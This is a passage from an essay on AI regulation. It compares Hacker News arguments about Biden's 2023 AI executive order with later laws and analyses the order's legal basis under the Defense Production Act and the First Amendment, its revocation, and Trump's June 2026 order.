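Several commenters wanted the government to leave models alone and regulate what people did with them. "Regulate AI applications, not fundamental research in it", one wrote in the later thread. In the main thread, one commenter wanted to ban automated decisions on insurance claims and on matters of life and death. Another thought the real problem was that victims of automated mistakes had nobody to appeal to, and proposed compulsory compensation to give banks and insurers a reason to fix their systems. A third wanted companies to publish tests showing, for instance, whether a model suggested different rents to people of different races.

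These proposals deal with harms that were already happening, most of which don't depend on how much computing power a system uses. A simple program can deny someone bail or an insurance payment. Biden's order also addressed such uses by committing the government to enforcing existing consumer protection law in areas such as healthcare, housing and financial services.

In a reply in the later thread, a commenter defended placing duties on model developers. The commenter argued that if a regulator set standards for the few companies that supply models and held them liable, the many businesses building on those models would not each have to prove the models were safe. The commenter expected this to slow some research but encourage investment in applications. Without such protection, they argued, only companies rich enough to absorb the legal risk would sell AI products.

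The reply makes sense as a design for a future law, but Biden's order gave businesses no protection from liability, and a report to Commerce would not have helped a hospital sued over a faulty diagnosis. The better reason to impose some duties on developers is that certain dangers arise before there is an application to regulate. A thief can steal a model's weights before its release, and rules for banks or hospitals would not prevent that. The order's questions about the security of weights addressed this risk while leaving researchers free to train whatever they wanted, so the choice between regulating research and regulating applications was less stark than it seemed in the thread.

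### Computing thresholds in later laws

Lawmakers kept using computing thresholds after Biden's order, though they did not all choose the same number. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Clark estimated that such a training run costs about $7 million, or $10 million including failures, and predicted that the EU would end up regulating far more companies than it expected. Epoch AI's list from mid-2025 has 33 models above 10^25. Only two of them, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10^26, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the EU threshold by the end of 2028. It also notes that the US government reused the order's 10^26 threshold in its AI Diffusion Framework to identify "controlled models".

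A commenter in the main thread asked whether Biden's order would apply to fine-tuning, in which someone trains an existing model further. Section 4.2(b) of the order does not say whether later training counts towards the total. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, uses the same 10^26 threshold and does count later training, including reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. But it covers a developer only if the developer itself has used, or intends to use, that much computing power, so a startup that makes small changes to someone else's large model is not covered.

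California also added a revenue test. Every developer above 10^26 operations must publish basic information about a new model and report serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments. New York's RAISE Act likewise applies only to large developers of the most advanced models, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

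SB 53 also deals with the objection that a fixed number goes out of date. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can check this. The department can only advise the legislature, whereas Biden's order let the Secretary of Commerce change the threshold.

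## Whether the order had legal force

Commenters in the main thread disagreed about whether Biden had the authority to bind AI developers with an executive order. A president needs an existing source of authority to do this, while a legislature such as California's can pass a law.

Some commenters thought Biden had clearly exceeded his authority. One called the reporting duty "a major constitutional overreach" and expected courts to overturn it at the first challenge. There were also complaints that the White House was regulating commerce "by executive fiat", when only Congress could do so. A few replied that Congress had already given the president wide powers over industry in the Defense Production Act, and that it was "a bit ambitious" to assume the order was unconstitutional. Other commenters thought the order could do very little. One concluded from the fact sheet that, apart from the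 first item and perhaps the second, the order only gave instructions to federal agencies, which had "NO POWER" over AI developers unless the developers were government contractors.

The commenter who went through the fact sheet considered the order both toothless and an overreach. The comment described most of the order as instructions to agencies, and argued that the one duty on developers would be unconstitutional if officials used it to stop a release. It ended, "Have a spine and everything will be all right". The two views are consistent because they apply to different provisions. It would be hard for a single provision to be both, since a court has little reason to strike down an instruction that binds nobody outside the government.

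Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), drew a similar distinction in testimony to a House subcommittee. In *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, Chilson (2024) counted 136 tasks for agencies, including 17 reports and 11 proposed regulations. He accepted that a president may tell agencies to gather information, apply their existing powers and manage their own use of AI. His main legal objection was to section 4.2, which put duties on private companies.

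Chilson also explained how instructions to agencies can indirectly affect companies. The FTC often treats a company that ignores established best practices as acting unfairly, and a court hearing a negligence claim could adopt NIST's testing standards as the standard of care. People who called the rest of the order toothless overlooked these effects.

### The power behind the reporting duty

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the government could direct industry for national defence. Three of its seven parts remain. Title I lets the president give defence contracts priority and allocate materials, services and facilities. Title III provides subsidies and loans to expand production. Title VII grants other powers, including one to collect information. Congress has since widened the Act's definition of "national defense" to include homeland security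 and the protection of critical infrastructure.

Hacker News commenters argued mostly about the wrong part of the Defense Production Act. One quoted a description of the president's power to control the civilian economy so that "scarce and critical materials" are available for defence, and suggested that if models did not count as scarce, GPUs would. This is the allocation power in Title I, which the law professor Alan Rozenshtein says presidents have barely used since the Korean War, when the government rationed aluminium and copper (*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, 2026). Another commenter objected that earlier presidents had used the Act to keep production in the United States, and could not see how it justified safety requirements.

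Biden was using the Defense Production Act to gather information, not to ration anything. Section 4.2 cited the Act without naming a provision, but Chilson and the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* both concluded that he was probably relying on section 705, the information-gathering power in Title VII. Commerce confirmed this in September 2024 by citing section 705 in the reporting rule it proposed in the Federal Register.

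Section 705, titled *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* in the U.S. Code, gives the president broad power to require reports from "any person", inspect records and property, and take sworn testimony, as "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer the Act. Since 2003 it has expressly covered studies of whether American industry can support national defence.

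The section also requires an official with the proper authority to define the scope and purpose of an inquiry beforehand, and it bars the inquiry if the government already has adequate data from another agency. If a company asks for confidential treatment, officials may not publish its information unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defence.

One commenter correctly explained that people outside the government generally face no penalty for violating an executive order. Here the penalties came from the statute, under which anyone who wilfully refuses a section 705 demand faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The government can also ask a federal court to order compliance. The fine would matter little to a company spending $100 million on a training run, but the threat of prison or a court order would be harder to ignore.

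### Whether the Act reached that far

The commenter who objected to rule by "executive fiat" could have cited *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to keep them running during the Korean War. But Truman had no statute authorising the seizure. Biden cited the Defense Production Act as his authority for section 4.2, so the dispute over that section was about how to read the Act.

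Republican politicians read the Act narrowly. *White House Overreach on AI* (2024) is the House Oversight Committee's record of the hearing where Chilson testified. The chair, Nancy Mace, called Biden's use of the Act "quite frankly, illegal" and asked, "What does this have to do with defense production?" She cited a letter to Commerce from the attorneys general of 20 states, who argued that the Act was for promoting production and did not allow the government to regulate a new technology. Chilson said that the Act was an emergency power and that there was no emergency.

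LawAI found these arguments "legally dubious", and the wording of the Defense Production Act supports that view. Section 705 does not require an emergency, and the Act's stated aims include meeting defence needs "during peacetime". Section 705 also covers studies of industry, so the government can collect information without ordering anyone to produce more.

Ashley Mehra, then a student at Yale Law School, made a better case against the order in *Executive Orders on AI* (2025). Mehra conceded that section 705 gives the president significant discretion. But the president may demand only the information needed to administer the Act, and the Act is about national defence. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, a federal appeals court had required a clear connection, or "nexus", between an order by President Clinton and the purposes of the statute he cited. Mehra thought Biden's concerns about discrimination,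 lost jobs and the labelling of AI content had no such connection to defence.

However, those concerns appear in the order's general statements of purpose. The reports were to cover matters much closer to defence, such as the theft of model weights and tests of whether models could help with biological weapons. Mehra also thought that courts would probably let President Trump require AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to protect against foreign adversaries. Such a rule would closely resemble section 4.2, apart from its stated purpose.

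Commerce explained the connection to defence in its proposed rule. It wrote that manufacturers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers already used AI, so the government needed to know whether the most powerful models were reliable and secure enough for military products, and that the government also needed to prepare for adversaries using such models to develop weapons. The explanation is plausible, but it came more than ten months after the order and reads partly like a justification written after the fact.

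Mehra's other argument relied on the major questions doctrine, under which courts hesitate to read vague statutory language as granting a power of vast economic or political significance. Mehra suggested that compliance might be expensive but gave no figures. Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that the new reports would take a combined 5,000 hours a year. For 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or roughly two months' work for one person. Even several times that would be little work for companies of this size.

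The duty's open-ended duration was harder to defend. According to LawAI, Commerce had mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys of defence-related industries, including one of the AI sector in 1994, but Biden wanted reports "on an ongoing basis". LawAI thought this unusual enough to raise concerns about executive overreach, and noted that President George H. W. Bush had objected in 1992 to collecting such data from companies in peacetime. A court would probably have upheld a single survey but was less certain to uphold permanent quarterly reporting, though section 705 seems broad enough to allow it.

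### Free speech

Other commenters relied on the First Amendment. One said the president could not regulate open-source projects because courts had treated code as speech since "ATT v BSD". That was the wrong case to cite, because AT&T's Unix subsidiary had sued over copyright and trade secrets.

Another commenter quoted a summary of the correct case, *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*. Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program he had written as a graduate student, but US export rules required him to get a licence first. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court held that his source code was protected speech and that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, a government ban on speech before publication. The quoted summary omitted that the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and that the government relaxed its rules before the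 judges could decide it again. *Bernstein* is therefore a weaker precedent than the thread suggested. Export rules would be hard to use against open-source developers now anyway because, as LawAI notes, they generally exempt published software.

The commenter who called the order toothless cited *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), the Pentagon Papers case. The Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a classified history of the Vietnam War because the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying a prior restraint. The decision makes such bans very hard to defend, even on grounds of national security, but it does not rule them out.

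If Biden had made the release of Llama 3 conditional on passing a government test, Meta could have cited both cases. But it would first have had to persuade a court that model weights count as speech, even though they are billions of numbers that nobody reads. Rozenshtein calls the related question of whether companies exercise First Amendment rights when they train their models "genuinely unsettled".

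But section 4.2 made companies report information to the government rather than stopping anyone from publishing a model, which raises the separate question of compelled speech. Courts are more likely to uphold a requirement that a business disclose facts than one that it disclose opinions. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let states require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in advertisements. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), however, the Ninth Circuit ruled against parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation.

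Biden's order mostly asked companies for facts about their models and the models' security, which they would send to the government in confidence. A First Amendment challenge to the reporting requirement would therefore have been difficult, and much weaker than the objections based on the Act.

### From the first survey to revocation

Commerce began collecting information before any court had considered these questions. It sent its mandatory survey in January 2024, and three days later the White House published a progress report, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024). In it, the administration announced that it had used the Defense Production Act to "compel developers of the most powerful AI systems" to report, as quoted in Mintz's *Biden's AI Executive Order Achieves First Major Milestones* (2024). Commerce revealed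 little about the survey, and LawAI could still find no public details of the requirements in mid-2024.

That January, Commerce also proposed its rule for cloud providers, which would require them to verify the identities of foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. This rule had a different legal basis, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president regulate certain foreign transactions after declaring a national emergency. In a message to Congress, printed as *House Document 118-75*, Biden linked these provisions to an existing emergency over foreign cyberattacks, so Chilson's objection that there was no emergency did not apply to them. Part of the proposal carried out an order that Trump had signed on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office. Commerce had not finalised the rule when Biden's term ended.

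The reporting rule that Commerce proposed in September 2024 would have made the survey permanent. A company would have sent its quarterly notice by email and then had 30 days to answer Commerce's questions. After its last reportable activity, it would have had to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing new to report. The proposal also partly answered the commenter's question about fine-tuning. Commerce counted fine-tuning as training, but companies would have had to report only training runs that exceeded the threshold. The public had until 11 October to comment, and there is no sign that Commerce finalised the rule in the three months left of Biden's term.

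The court challenge that commenters expected does not seem to have come. LawAI knew of no lawsuit by mid-2024, and no court appears to have ruled on section 4.2 before Trump revoked the order. The companies with the clearest right to sue had little reason to, since the reports were confidential and imposed little burden. Many had already made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, and Apple became the 16th company to join in July 2024 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment*, 2024). Startups and open-weight developers below the thresholds had no reporting requirement to challenge.

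Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. By then agencies had finished much of the work. In July 2024 they told the White House they had completed every task due within 270 days. Revocation did not undo published work such as NTIA's report on open weights, or the disclosures companies had already made to Commerce.

The order's continuing duties lapsed. Commerce no longer had instructions to demand reports and had not issued a final rule that could outlast the order. Three days later, Trump told agencies to review everything they had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with his own AI policy.

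The Defense Production Act remained available. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein thought Hegseth probably meant Title I, which would let the government demand the product itself, a far more coercive power than requiring reports. He pointed out that Republicans had called Biden's milder use of the Act "overreach". He also thought Biden's order had made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the Act did not cover AI at all.

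### The June 2026 order

Trump's order of 2 June 2026 largely avoids the question of statutory power because companies can choose whether to take part. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a framework under which developers could let the government use their most capable models. The government would have access for up to 30 days before a developer shared the model with other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. Trump cited no particular statute and did not need one to give these instructions.

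Trump told agencies to build a classified test of a model's cyber capabilities instead of setting a computing threshold. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can ask whether a model qualifies, but they cannot work it out from public information as they could with Biden's threshold of 10^26 operations. Under Section 3(c), the order does not create mandatory licensing or require approval before release. That would have reassured many commenters in 2023, though Congress could still create a licensing system.

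Commenters in a Hacker News thread about the order repeated several of the 2023 arguments. One wrote that executive orders "can only command the federal government", so this one was mostly pointless. Another replied that the government could still influence AI companies as a major customer and source of funding. A third wanted Congress to make AI rules after a public debate instead of leaving them to "royal decree". Others predicted "a bigger moat for incumbents" and suspected that complaints about open models released without review would lead to a ban. Another commenter argued that the problem is doing something bad with a tool, "knife or LLM", and that existing laws already cover this. Earlier commenters had similarly wanted to regulate applications instead of models. A knife collector replied that he or she was not sure about dropping all knife laws, but feared that AI regulators would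 focus on improbable dangers while the truly dangerous uses became normal or moved into a legal grey area.

The argument about thresholds shifted to the government's unpublished test. One participant asked why the government could not release it, and another compared the secrecy to the CIA keeping quiet about flaws it finds in Windows. Some also worried that officials would use the reviews to punish companies whose models gave answers the administration disliked. A few commenters in 2023 had likewise suspected that "safety" meant censorship, but people now had less confidence that courts would intervene. One thought companies would complain and then comply, because an executive order "can get annoying to fight".
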